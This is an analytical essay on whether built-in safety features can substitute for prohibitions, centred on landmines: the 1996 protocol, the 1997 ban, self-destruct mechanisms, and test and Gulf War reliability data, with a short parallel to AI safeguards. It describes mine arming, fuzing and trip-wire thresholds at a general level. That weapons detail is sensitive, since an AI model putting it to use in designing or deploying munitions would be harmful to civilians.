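# Technical Safety Features as Substitutes for Prohibition: Landmines, Other Weapons and AI

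## Two ways to limit a dangerous technology

A government can limit the harm from a dangerous technology by banning it, or by allowing it only if manufacturers build in safety features. Most regulation of consumer products takes the second approach, and few people object. Weapons are a harder case because they are meant to do harm, and the dispute is over how much of that harm falls on the wrong people.

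Anti-personnel landmines provide the clearest test of whether to require safety features in a dangerous technology or ban it. In the 1990s the United States and some other governments argued that any ban should exempt mines that switch themselves off after a set time, since these would not endanger farmers and children years after a war. The states that revised the existing rules on mines in 1996 largely accepted that reasoning and set technical standards. The states that wrote a separate treaty in 1997 rejected it and banned all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. Both agreements are still in force, and their long record bears on why safety features or bans prevailed, both for mines and for other weapons where governments faced the same choice. It also bears on what this history suggests for artificial intelligence, where people disagree about whether safeguards can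 make a dangerous capability acceptable.

### Features, bans and the rules in between

A safety feature is something built into a product to reduce the harm it can do. Many lawnmowers have a bar on the handle that stops the blade when the user lets go. The mower still cuts grass, and the bar protects careless people as well as careful ones, unless someone tapes it down.

A prohibition is a rule that forbids making, holding or using a thing, whatever features it has. The US ban on lawn darts, which players threw at a target on the grass, is an example. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC (1988), knew of three children who had died in accidents with the darts and estimated that hospital emergency rooms were treating 670 injuries a year. It turned to a ban after deciding that voluntary agreements on stricter labelling and marketing were not working. According to their findings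 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the commissioners also considered performance requirements, which would have separated tolerable darts from dangerous ones. The rule they adopted, in the same Code, covers every lawn dart: "Any lawn dart is a banned hazardous product."

Some rules fall between these two and combine a ban with a safety feature. A conditional prohibition forbids a thing until someone shows that stated safeguards work. For example, a company may not sell a new medicine until its trials have satisfied a regulator. A technical exemption excludes products with specified safety features from a ban. In England's smoke control areas, for instance, a household may not burn wood in an open fireplace but may burn it in an approved type of stove.

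Conditional prohibitions and technical exemptions both let a safe enough product through, but they differ in who has to prove what, and when. Under a conditional prohibition, the drug company must show that each new drug is safe enough, and the ban holds if the evidence falls short. Under a technical exemption, officials decide in advance which stove designs are good enough, and anyone who buys one may use it. If an approved design turns out to smoke, the neighbours will breathe the smoke before officials revise the list. The United States asked for a technical exemption for landmines, so much depended on how well the safety features worked.

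### Mines for people and mines for vehicles

A mine is a munition that lies under, on or near the ground and explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. The soldier who lays it chooses where it goes, but not when it explodes or whom it harms.

An anti-personnel mine is a mine that a person sets off. FSD, a Swiss demining organisation, puts the weight needed to set off a pressure-activated mine at around 5 kg, about half the weight of a one-year-old child, and the pull needed on a tripwire at as little as 2 kg. Blast mines typically destroy the foot or leg that treads on them. Bounding mines spring to about groin height and throw metal fragments in every direction. Aircraft and rockets can scatter smaller types in large numbers. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium explains in *Anti-personnel landmines* that armies laid these mines to protect their positions,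 to slow attackers or channel them into the line of fire, and to stop enemy soldiers from lifting anti-tank mines.

An anti-vehicle mine, also called an anti-tank mine, is designed to be set off by a vehicle. It carries a much larger charge than an anti-personnel mine, and its fuze generally needs more than 100 kg of pressure, so a person can usually walk over it unharmed. It is no better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians. *The Humanitarian and Developmental Impact of Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2014), by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concluded that none of the fuzes in use could reliably distinguish a military target from a civilian one. The report found that tractors in Cambodia were setting off these mines in fields where people had walked and farmed by hand for years without trouble.

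States have banned anti-personnel mines but only lightly restricted anti-vehicle ones, so the line between the two types matters in law. But a person can set off some anti-vehicle mines too, because they carry an anti-handling device, which fires when someone tampers with the mine. The 1996 rules define an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" for a person to explode. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998), who both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explain that the ICRC opposed the word "primarily" because a government could claim that an obvious anti-personnel mine had some other main purpose. The 1997 definition omits the word but specifies that an anti-handling device does not turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel one. Norwegian People's Aid, in *Anti-Personnel Landmines and Anti-Vehicle Mines*, argues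 that both types should face the same ban, since neither leaves a person to judge when to apply force.

### How mines became a humanitarian crisis

The ordinary anti-personnel mine was persistent, meaning that it had no mechanism to destroy or disable itself and could stay live for decades. US government experts estimated in 1993 that more than 65 million had been laid over the previous fifteen years. Landmine Monitor (1999), the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, cited this estimate to explain the origins of the landmine crisis. Most of the worst-affected countries had made none of these mines. Foreign suppliers had shipped them in, or foreign armies had laid them.

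Anti-personnel mines were far cheaper to buy than to clear. *Basic Facts*, an ICRC fact sheet (Doswald-Beck, Herby and Dorais-Slakmon, 1995), put the price of a mine at $3 to $75 and the cost of clearing one at $300 to $1,000. Metal detectors could not find plastic mines, and often the only sure method was to search the ground inch by inch with a bayonet or a screwdriver. The locations of mines were often unknown too. Of some 330,000 mines laid around Cuito Cuanavale in Angola, only 80,000 had known locations.

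As the proxy wars of the Cold War ended, aid organisations arrived to help with reconstruction and found that mines obstructed nearly all their work. Six of them founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. *Landmines* (1993), a long study by Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, called mines "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion" and argued for a total ban. The ICRC publicly supported a ban in February 1994.

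The best evidence of how mines harmed civilians comes from *Social cost of land mines in four countries* (Andersson, Palha da Sousa and Paredes, 1995), which surveyed 32,904 households in 206 communities in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique between May 1994 and March 1995. About 6% of households had a mine victim, and a third of the victims had died in the blast. Over half the incidents in Bosnia arose from military activity, but in the other three countries victims were mostly farming, herding or walking between villages. In the Cambodian sample, 61% of victims had gone into debt to pay for treatment. Accidents in the Afghan, Cambodian and Mozambican samples rose from 195 in 1980–1983 to 610 in 1990–1993, although some of that rise may be because families forget older accidents or no longer exist to report them.

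The damage to farming was large but very uneven. Without mines, the Cambodian households could have cultivated 135% more land; in Mozambique the figure was 3.6%. Andersson and colleagues warn against treating their results as nationally representative, because fighting and poor records limited where they could go, and they acknowledge that affected communities may have overstated their losses. Their survey is still much more reliable than most figures circulating at the time, and it corrects the share of children in one of them. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium repeats an estimate from the 1990s of around 26,000 victims a year, about half of them children, but in the four-country survey roughly one victim in ten was under 15.

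The global counts of mines were even less reliable. The most quoted figure was 110 million mines in 64 countries. A 1994 report by the UN Secretary-General, which Doswald-Beck and colleagues quote, put the cost of clearing them at about $33 billion. That is 110 million multiplied by $300, the lowest estimate of the cost per mine. According to the same report, deminers had cleared roughly 100,000 mines in the previous year, while combatants had laid about two million more. Four years later, the US State Department cut the estimate of mines in the ground to between 60 and 70 million, a number its demining representative called "still staggering, but clearly more manageable," according to USIA's *Inderfurth Puts Number of Landmines at 60-70 Million* (1998).

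Early estimates of mine numbers tended to fall sharply when people checked them. Landmine Monitor's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (1999) gives the example of Kuwait, where experts expected about 7 million mines after the Gulf War but the total was 1.7 million. Egypt's figure of 23 million probably came from counting every kind of munition as a mine, and a closer look at the records suggested about 2 million. The State Department's revised total was a rough extrapolation that applied the proportional correction for twelve badly affected countries to the rest of the world.

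The harm from mines does not follow their number very closely, so the crisis was not necessarily exaggerated to the same degree as the number of mines. In 1996 deminers from Norwegian People's Aid spent three months clearing a village in Mozambique and found four mines. The village's entire population, around 10,000 people, had abandoned it for fear of mines.

That village is a useful case for judging safety features. If the problem with mines is that they outlast the war, a mine that reliably stops working after a few months solves most of it. If the problem is that mines can't distinguish a soldier from a child, a timer only shortens the danger. And if people stay off any land they believe is mined, a timer may not help them much, since a field of dead mines looks the same as a field of live ones until somebody checks.

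### The 1996 standard and the 1997 ban

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, and its members decide by consensus. Its mine rules are in the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II, which restricts anti-personnel mines without banning them. Every such mine must contain enough metal, or something equivalent, for ordinary equipment to detect it. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves, with self-deactivation as a back-up, and a technical annex limits how many may fail. Soldiers may lay persistent mines by hand, but generally only inside a marked and fenced area that they monitor and must clear before abandoning. In effect, the protocol forbids persistent mines outside such areas but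 allows mines that have the required safety features.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Treaty, came out of frustration with that result. More than 40 states already favoured a total ban when the CCW talks closed in May 1996, but the consensus rule prevented one, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW. More than 120 of them signed the treaty in December 1997. The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, as published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), commits each member "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can request more time for clearance. The only exceptions let them keep a small number of mines for training and research in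 detection, clearance and destruction, and transfer mines in order to destroy them. There is no exception for mines that switch themselves off, although the United States pressed for special terms at the final negotiations in Oslo. The preamble still welcomes Amended Protocol II, the 1996 standard, and urges states to ratify it quickly, and a government can belong to both.

### The parallel dispute over AI

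AI developers and the governments that oversee them now face a similar choice. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help people defend computer networks or attack them, and a model with expert knowledge of biology could help develop a vaccine or a pathogen. Some hold that a company may build such a model if it adds AI safeguards, meaning safety features in or around the system, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output, or keeping a control that shuts it down. Others want a conditional prohibition, under which nobody may build or release the model until its developer has shown that the safeguards work. Still others think that some capabilities should not exist in any model, however well guarded. The comparison with mines is loose in at least one respect, because a capable AI model has many civilian uses and an anti-personnel mine has none.

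## How self-destructing mines work and what the 1996 standard demands

The mines that the United States wanted to exempt from a ban were scatterable mines already in its stockpile. Scatterable mines are small enough for aircraft, artillery shells or truck-mounted launchers to throw out in large numbers, and every American model had a timer that destroyed it after hours or days. The timer suited the army as well as civilians. A commander who closes a road with mines may want to use that road two days later, and *FM 20-32 Mine/Countermine Operations*, a US Army field manual, lists the chance to counterattack over the same ground among the advantages of these weapons. That military value helps explain why the United States began producing self-destruct mechanisms in 1978, fourteen years before the campaign for a ban. The date comes from *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines*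 (2002), a US paper on anti-vehicle mines for the other governments in the CCW.

### From launch to self-destruction

Armies usually scatter anti-personnel mines together with the anti-tank mines they protect. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the main systems in *Current Types of U.S. Landmines*. Gator mines are dropped from aircraft, and the Air Force dispenser holds 72 anti-tank and 22 anti-personnel mines. Volcano, a launcher for trucks and helicopters, can lay 960 mines along about a kilometre. In both systems, the crew sets the mines to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Artillery mines have a self-destruct time of 4 or 48 hours, which is set at the factory.

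A mine cannot arm until it has received two separate signals at launch. According to the Army manual, one is usually physical, such as spin or acceleration, and the other is electronic. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct clock. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the two signals for artillery mines as the force of firing and the spin of the shell, and for Gator mines as the movement of a pin and an electrical signal.

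A short delay follows so that the mine can come to rest and the vehicle that launched it can get clear. The delay lasts up to a minute after impact for artillery mines and about two minutes for the anti-personnel mines in Gator and Volcano. The mine then tests its own circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and blow up at once.

The remaining mines are now live. A Gator or Volcano anti-personnel mine is a squat cylinder 12 cm across, with eight trip wires that look like fine olive-green thread and spring out as far as 12 metres. A pull of 405 grams on any wire breaks a circuit and detonates the mine, and the fragments can kill people 15 metres away.

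If nobody disturbs the mine, it destroys itself when 80% to 100% of its set time has passed. A 4-hour mine may therefore explode from 3 hours 12 minutes onwards, and a 15-day mine from day 12. These explosions are also a hazard. If an anti-tank mine is lying on its edge when it explodes, the slug of metal meant for a tank's belly can in theory fly 640 metres. FAS reports, however, that tests showed the risk was acceptable for troops more than 235 metres from the minefield's safety zone.

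No live mines should remain once the set time ends, but soldiers must treat any mine they find later as unexploded ordnance. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the manual gives an expected failure rate of 2 to 5% for American scatterable mines, while the Pentagon claims that 99.99% self-destruct as intended.

A mine whose self-destruct mechanism fails still has a limited life, because it needs electricity to explode. Its battery should run out within 120 days of launch, and after that pulling the trip wire won't set it off.

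### Why the mines have two mechanisms

The American paper of 2002 compares self-destruct to an alarm clock and self-deactivation to a flashlight. Like an alarm clock, self-destruct has to do something at the right moment, so engineers call it an active mechanism. If its timer stops or its detonator misfires, the mine stays where it is and can still kill. A flashlight left on will go out when its battery runs down. Self-deactivation is fail-safe in the same way, since a battery that fails early only makes the mine harmless sooner.

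According to the paper, relying on the battery to run down is not enough on its own. The battery might keep the mine live for 120 days where a timer would allow 30, and troops would have no exact time at which they could safely advance. The casing and explosive also stay in the field. Self-neutralisation, which the paper likens to a microwave oven switching itself off, is as punctual as self-destruct and avoids an explosion, but deminers may have to clear the dead mine as if it were live. For anti-personnel mines, the United States judged self-destruct far superior because deminers then only have to check that nothing remains.

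The paper's claim that self-deactivation "always works" is too strong, because batteries do not always behave as designers expect. In *Pursuit Deterrent Munition Reserve-Cell Ammonia Battery Redesign Analysis*, Printz (1991) describes a battery that caused trouble in a mine that American special forces were to lay by hand behind enemy lines. The designers had adapted the mine from an artillery mine and given it several safeguards. It would blow up at a set time, or if its voltage fell too low or its electronics malfunctioned, and a resistor drained the battery so that it would be flat by the deadline.

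In cold conditions some of these mines exploded within minutes of arming, and others exploded after the deadline, when people nearby had reason to think they were gone. The engineers traced the fault to the battery, which was activated by breaking a glass capsule of ammonia inside it. In the artillery version the shell was spinning when the capsule broke, but a mine placed by hand does not spin, and in the cold the ammonia did not always activate the battery properly.

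The Army redesigned the battery, and 48 mines with the new version passed tests in heat and cold. The result was encouraging, but the sample was far too small to prove that the mine met its safety limit of one late explosion per 1,000 mines. The batteries in the late mines would presumably have run flat eventually, but a safety standard has to set a date by which mines are harmless, and these batteries made that date uncertain.

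### What the Technical Annex requires

The 1996 rules require both mechanisms. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the text of Amended Protocol II, sets two limits in its Technical Annex for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets deliver:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- No more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days, with the two mechanisms working together.

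The combination is less demanding than the second figure suggests. If the timer fails in 100 mines out of 1,000, the batteries only have to disable 99 of those 100. The United States told the CCW that its own mines did much better than the standard required and that any country could buy suitable technology commercially.

Both limits apply only to "activated" mines. A mine that breaks on landing and never arms counts towards neither, even though it still contains explosive and must be cleared. The limits also concern how a manufacturer has designed and built the mine. The protocol prescribes no test to show that a model complies and does not provide for inspections. Members report each year on matters including the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and agree to consult one another about problems.

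Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same two limits unless soldiers lay them inside a marked, fenced and monitored area. An army that leaves such an area must clear it unless another country's forces agree to take over that duty. These safeguards are outside the mine itself and depend on soldiers staying to maintain them.

An army that loses the ground to an enemy attack no longer has to guard or clear the mines. The force that captures the area must protect civilians "to the maximum extent feasible", but may not know where the mines are. Even after the fighting ends, the side that laid the mines may withhold its records for security reasons while either army remains on the other's territory. Some governments also interpret the marking rule loosely. In a declaration in the United Nations treaty record, Russia said the state border could serve as part of the marking where armed intruders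 repeatedly tried to cross it.

A further exception covers mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may use these without a fence for up to 72 hours if the mines are right beside the unit that laid them and the unit keeps civilians away.

The rules for anti-vehicle mines are much weaker. Scattered ones need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a self-deactivating back-up only "to the extent feasible", with no percentages or deadlines. Hand-laid ones need neither. The American paper of 2002 supported a proposal to require both features in all scattered anti-vehicle mines. According to a United Nations record, governments still disagreed in 2006, after four years of talks, about limiting how long these mines stay live.

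On joining the protocol, a state could also declare that it would defer the self-destruct and self-deactivation requirements for up to nine years, but only for mines made before the protocol took effect on 3 December 1998. The nine years ran from that date, so Russia, which joined in March 2005, had less than three years left. During the deferral, a state had to minimize its use of the old mines and could not export them. Scattered mines still had to meet at least one of the two requirements, and hand-laid mines outside marked areas had to self-deactivate.

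Belarus, China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine claimed a deferral on these requirements, while Hungary formally declined one. The last deferrals ended on 3 December 2007. Speaking for Human Rights Watch, Hiznay (2008) complained in *Statement on General Observations, 10th Annual Conference of States Parties* that the deadline had passed with little information on whether and how those states had complied, and that no other member had asked them.

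### Measuring the danger in mine-years

The United States proposed counting mine-years to show how much the standard protects civilians. One mine-year is one live mine in the ground for one year. The reasoning is that the danger depends on both how many mines an army lays and how long they stay live.

Suppose an army lays 1,000 persistent mines and nobody clears them for 30 years. If they all stay live, they add up to 30,000 mine-years. Now suppose it lays 1,000 mines that only just meet the 1996 standard:

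- All 1,000 are live for the full 30 days, which makes about 82 mine-years (1,000 × 30/365).
- The 100 that fail to self-destruct stay live until day 120, which adds about 25 (100 × 90/365).
- One mine survives both mechanisms and lasts for the rest of the 30 years, which adds almost 30.

The total is about 137 mine-years, a reduction of 99.5%. The American paper gives 99.6%, without the calculation behind it. The two figures agree if the batteries of the 100 leftover mines fail at a steady rate between day 30 and day 120, rather than all on day 120.

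The same method shows how much each mechanism contributes. In the table below, the timer fails in 10% of mines, and the battery fails to disable 1% of mines by day 120.

| Mines laid | Mine-years over 30 years | Cut compared with 1,000 persistent mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 persistent mines | 30,000 | none |
| 1,000 with self-destruct only | about 3,070 | 90% |
| 1,000 with self-deactivation only | about 630 | 98% |
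| 1,000 with both, just meeting the standard | about 137 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 with both, just meeting the standard | about 1,370 | 95% |

On these assumptions, the battery protects civilians more than the timer does. The last row allows for armies laying more mines if they expect them to disappear, which is a reasonable worry. The Army manual warns that some commanders may see scatterable mines as an easy solution, though its concern is that units will run out of them. Even so, an army would have to lay about 220 times as many mines to cancel the benefit.

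The starting figure of 30,000 is probably too high, because some persistent mines stop working when moisture corrodes them or frost distorts them, and deminers, animals and people remove others. But if persistent mines last only ten years on average, and the one surviving mine does too, the cut is still almost 99%. The American calculation is therefore a good argument that self-destructing mines leave far less danger behind after a war, provided that the mines perform as the standard requires.

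It is a much weaker guide to the danger while the mines are live. A thousand mines live for 30 days and one mine live for 82 years add up to the same number of mine-years, but the danger to people living nearby is very different. Villagers may learn where one old mine lies and walk around it, but a thousand new ones can land overnight during a war, when people may be fleeing across unfamiliar fields. The protocol requires the army to warn civilians in advance, "unless circumstances do not permit".

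The self-destruct timer also doesn't affect whom a mine can kill while it is active. The National Academies list the inability to tell combatants from noncombatants among the disadvantages of current mines. A child who catches a trip wire on the second day of a 15-day setting is in the same danger as a soldier.

### What a timer costs, and what an operator costs

Safety features that meet the standard are cheap. The United States estimated that building self-destruct and self-deactivation into a new mine design would add less than $20 per mine, and that enough metal to make a mine detectable would cost about 8 cents. Clearing a mine cost hundreds of dollars in the 1990s, so for the world as a whole the features cost far less than clearance. A poor army that can buy a basic mine for $3 has less reason to add them, because it would pay several times as much for each mine and the savings on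 clearance might go to somebody else.

Making a mine distinguish soldiers from civilians is harder, and the usual method is to have a person fire it. The American Claymore, which sprays 700 steel balls across a 60-degree arc, has long worked this way. A soldier watches the ground in front of it and sets it off through a wire. Both the 1996 rules and the Mine Ban Treaty allow this because the victim does not trigger the explosion. If soldiers attach a trip wire instead, the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the mine and the 1996 rules restrict it.

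The Pentagon wanted something similar to replace its persistent mines. Planning guidance from July 1997, which the National Academies' *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) reproduces, allowed both lethal and non-lethal alternatives but required any lethal one to discriminate. One result was Spider, which Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* describes. Soldiers set out up to 63 control units by hand, each with as many as six canisters that together cover a full circle. The canisters can hold steel balls or a non-lethal filling. When a person touches a trip wire, the unit sends an encrypted signal to a soldier with a laptop, who decides whether to fire.

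Spider also keeps the fail-safe battery, so a unit goes dead when its battery runs out, after at least 30 days. Until then it transmits its position by GPS, so that soldiers can switch it off, collect it and use it again. The operator, who works from a laptop, may be more than a kilometre away, or about four kilometres away with a signal repeater. The alert shows only that something has touched a wire, so the operator needs a view of the spot, or a report from someone who has one, to know whether it was a soldier or a child.

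All this made Spider expensive and hard to use. Under the Army's 2004 plans, each munition would cost about $2,250, including development, which was more than a hundred times the estimated cost of adding self-destruct and self-deactivation to a mine. In tests in May 2010, the control units missed their reliability and reuse targets, which Pentagon evaluators blamed on the system's complexity and poor training. They calculated that a platoon with 20 units could use 86 disposable batteries, costing $2,400, in a 60-hour operation. Spider entered service in June 2011, but in January 2013 the evaluators still saw too little improvement in the units' reliability or in how much training soldiers needed.

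The design also included a "battle override" mode, in which the trip wires fire the canisters directly, without a person deciding to fire. With the override on, a person's touch sets off the explosion, which is what makes a munition an anti-personnel mine under the Mine Ban Treaty.

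## What tests and the Gulf War showed about reliability

The calculation in favour of self-destructing mines assumes that they work as the 1996 standard requires. The United States tested tens of thousands of these mines at a proving ground, and none was left live. In the Gulf War of 1991, American forces scattered more than 100,000 of them across Kuwait and Iraq. After the war, a company that cleared one part of Kuwait reported almost 2,000 American mines that had failed to destroy themselves.

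Both results could be right, because the American tests counted live mines and the company counted all duds. Some duds break on landing or never arm, and touching one is unlikely to set it off. Others arm but fail to self-destruct, and these live mines can still kill.

### The proving-ground tests

In July 2002 the United States told the other governments in the CCW that it had tested 35,093 anti-personnel and 31,165 anti-vehicle mines "under full range of conditions". After 15 days, the longest self-destruct setting, none was live. According to GAO, the tests took place over 14 years.

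This is a very good record, but it cannot show that the risk is zero. Suppose that every mine has the same small chance, p, of staying live. The chance that all 66,258 mines pass is then (1 − p) to the power of 66,258. That chance is 5% when p is about 45 in a million and lower when p is higher, so 45 in a million is the 95% upper bound on p. For anti-personnel mines alone, the sample is smaller, so the bound rises to about 85 in a million. Both figures apply to a war only if the mines and conditions there resemble those in the tests.

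American officials have claimed much higher reliability. The Pentagon told GAO that self-destruct was 99.99% reliable and that the battery back-up worked in more than 99.999% of mines. The paper for the CCW from the same year put self-destruct at 99.9999%, which means a hundred times fewer failures. In 2020 the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* put the chance of an American mine still being active after its set period at 6 in a million. The table shows how many mines would have to pass without a failure to support each claim with 95% confidence.

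| Official claim | Failures per million | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruct works in 99.99% of mines | 100 | about 30,000 |
| Battery back-up works in 99.999% | 10 | about 300,000 |
| A mine stays active in 6 cases per million | 6 | about 500,000 |
| Self-destruct works in 99.9999% | 1 | about 3 million |

The tests are large enough to support only the first claim. They are consistent with a rate of 6 in a million, which would predict 0.4 live mines among 66,258. But a perfect record would not be very surprising at three times that rate either.

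The Department of Defense published no tests or method for the 2020 figure. It may have combined estimates for separate parts of the mine, which is a normal way to assess failures too rare to observe. Multiplying the two failure rates that the department gave in 2002 would produce one live mine in a billion, so the later figure must rest on something else. Multiplying also assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. That assumption did not hold for the special forces mine with the ammonia battery, where a single fault could leave a mine live past its deadline despite both safeguards.

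Ordinary trials provide little evidence about the back-up, because if no mine is live after 15 days, testers cannot check whether any battery would have run down by day 120. Age also makes reliability uncertain. The United States put the shelf life of many mines at about 30 years and warned in 2002 that some scatterable systems from the 1970s were nearing that age.

### Failures in other tests and on difficult ground

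The Army manual estimates that 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct. Many of these may be mines that never armed, which would explain why the estimate looks incompatible with the proving-ground record. In tests of Gator, GAO found that 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground. Of the survivors, 97% of the anti-tank mines and 95% of the anti-personnel mines armed. About 4% of the anti-tank mines and 6% of the anti-personnel mines were therefore left on the ground as duds that never armed, close to the manual's range.

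A test of Volcano, which scatters the same kind of mine, shows the types of failure more clearly. Of 564 mines, 66 (nearly 12%) failed. These included 24 that did not arm, six that exploded early, one that exploded late and one hazardous dud, which could still explode. That failure rate is poor for an army that wants a working minefield, but most of the failures that GAO itemised posed little threat to civilians after a war.

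Even so, one hazardous dud in 564 is more than expected from the official figures. If only one mine in 10,000 stayed live, about one test of this size in 18 would produce a hazardous dud. The result may have been bad luck, or the actual rate may have been higher than the Pentagon believed.

Other American mines had problems too. An Army study in July 2000 put the dud rate of RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired by artillery, at over 7% with short-duration fuzes and over 10% with long-duration ones. The Army suspended one lot of ADAM, RAAM's anti-personnel counterpart, after it failed a reliability test. It also suspended a hand-placed munition called SLAM, which had not self-destructed at the selected time, and told soldiers never to approach one that had been armed. The Pentagon said that all American mines since 1970 had used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, so GAO suggested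 that they might share the same faults.

According to field manuals, scatterable mines are also less reliable on sand, hillsides, vegetation, snow and hard surfaces. RAAM and ADAM mines have to come to rest within 30 seconds of impact or they will not arm, which is a problem on a slope. Between 5 and 15% of scatterable mines land on their edges. Rocks and plants can stop the trip wires from spreading, mines break apart on roads, and a mine that settles at an angle in snow may set off its own anti-handling device.

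Most of these effects make a mine useless or make it explode too soon, so they would produce many more duds but not necessarily more live mines. Sand also hides whatever is left. Marines in the Gulf found that the wind buried surface mines and uncovered buried ones.

### Nearly 2,000 duds in one sector of Kuwait

The Gulf War remains the best test of these mines in combat, although the records are poor. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps told GAO that they had used 117,634 self-destructing mines. The Army had no confirmed record of using any but was unsure about two minefields. More than 99% of the total were Gators, which aircraft dropped on an airbase, on routes Iraqi forces might take and on suspected hiding places for missile launchers.

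Kuwait divided the battlefield into seven sectors for clearance and gave one, of about 3,100 square kilometres, to an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS). The company employed more than 500 people, about 150 of them retired US military bomb-disposal experts. It reported finding 1,977 American mine duds in its sector, along with about 118,000 duds from other American submunitions. At the Pentagon's failure rate of one in 10,000, all the mines US forces reported using in the war should have left about 12 duds.

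| Type of mine | Reported used in the whole war | Duds reported in the CMS sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 |
| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 |
| RAAM, anti-tank | 432 | 746 |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 |

The Department of Defense objected strongly to a draft of the GAO report. It said that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of different mines. The RAAM figure was one example, since US forces had fired only 432 of those mines and could not have left 746 duds. CMS had also reported signs that mines had been used to attack an aircraft, though mines are not used that way. The department complained that the draft mixed up mines with other unexploded ordnance, which made the mines look less reliable than they were. It said there was no evidence that American mines had caused any of the unexplained American casualties,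 and that a study of a single war was not an objective analysis of how useful mines are.

The objection about RAAM is a good one. CMS had recorded the 746 duds as M75 mines, which belong to a different American system that the Pentagon said nobody used in the war. Even at the Army's dud rate of around 10%, 432 RAAM mines would leave only about 43 duds. The ADAM figure is also suspicious, although the department didn't mention it. If US forces fired only 432, 185 duds would mean 43% had failed.

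Removing RAAM from the count still leaves 1,231 duds. Removing ADAM as well leaves 1,046, all of them Gators. That is almost 90 times the number of duds expected for the whole war, and they came from one sector of one of the two countries where the mines fell. Misidentification alone could explain the gap only if CMS had also misidentified nearly all the Gators.

Some evidence suggests the count was more careful than that. The Pentagon's project manager for mines visited the operation in 1992 and considered its techniques, training and records thorough and accurate. Kuwait paid the company by the area it cleared, so the company had nothing to gain by inflating the count. The Army had used the CMS data to estimate the cost of clearing a battlefield, and the Pentagon used those calculations in a report to Congress in 2000. GAO removed the aircraft example but kept the count, noting that the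 Pentagon had offered no alternative data.

The reported mix of Gator duds is still odd. Aircraft dropped more than three anti-tank mines for every anti-personnel mine, but CMS reported four anti-personnel duds for every anti-tank dud. The anti-personnel mines may have failed more often in sand, or the clearance teams may have confused the two types. Such confusion would affect the count of each type more than the total.

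### Whether the duds were dangerous

Two months before the Pentagon sent its objections, the United States told other governments that clearance teams had found and destroyed 1% of the mines from the Gulf War. It said these mines had broken or never activated and were harmless. It also said that no mine had exploded after its self-destruct time and that there were no known civilian or friendly casualties.

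The two sides' counts of duds were close, but they disagreed about whether the duds were dangerous. One per cent of the total in that paper is about 1,650 mines, compared with 1,977 in the CMS report, or 1,231 without RAAM.

The paper put the number of mines used at 165,030, about 47,000 more than the services reported to GAO. Nobody has reconciled the two totals. The higher total is consistent with a suggestion by some Pentagon experts that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than the records showed. But it does little to explain the number of duds, because it raises the expected number only from 12 to 17.

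The Gator tests support the American explanation. If 4% of the anti-tank mines and 6% of the anti-personnel mines never became live, the 116,770 Gators would have left about 5,200 harmless duds across Kuwait and Iraq, so a thousand in one sector would not be unusual. The Pentagon therefore had little reason to dispute a count that its own test results could explain.

But some duds may still have been dangerous. Former CMS staff, all retired from the US military, told GAO that the duds could have exploded if someone disturbed them. Some described what they believed were Gators exploding with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and suspected the desert heat. They may have misidentified what exploded. If they were right, those mines were still dangerous with flat batteries, because explosive can go off without its electric fuze.

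The Volcano test produced one hazardous dud and 24 that had not armed. If the same ratio held for the 1,046 Gators in the CMS sector, about 40 of them were hazardous. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single hazardous dud, and the true number could be anywhere from one to about 200. Forty live mines would still be below the 1996 standard's limit of one in 1,000, or about 117 for the total number of Gators used. But they would be more than the Pentagon's failure rate allows, even before counting the other six sectors and Iraq.

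The United States went further and argued that, even in the worst case, its mines had beaten every CCW requirement by a factor of ten. That is correct for the 10% limit at 30 days. But if all the duds had still been functional at 120 days, the mines would have exceeded the limit of one in 1,000 by a factor of ten. The argument therefore holds only if most of the duds were no longer functional, which was the point in dispute.

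The services attributed 81 of the 1,364 American casualties in the Gulf War to mines: 35 to Iraqi mines, 46 to unidentified mines and none to American mines. But the records were often too confused to show what had caused a casualty. According to one document, a soldier hit a trip wire and set off a mine, while according to another, the same soldier stepped on an Iraqi cluster bomb. GAO concluded that American mines might have caused some of the unexplained casualties, but that there was no way of knowing. It did not study harm to civilians after the war, so the claim of no known civilian casualties had no independent check.

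Opponents of the mines also overstated the casualty evidence. Human Rights Watch's *"Smart" Mines Are a Dumb Solution* stated that mines had caused 34% of American casualties in the war and used the figure to argue against self-destructing mines. The services' own count gives 6%, and includes no casualty known to have been caused by a self-destructing mine.

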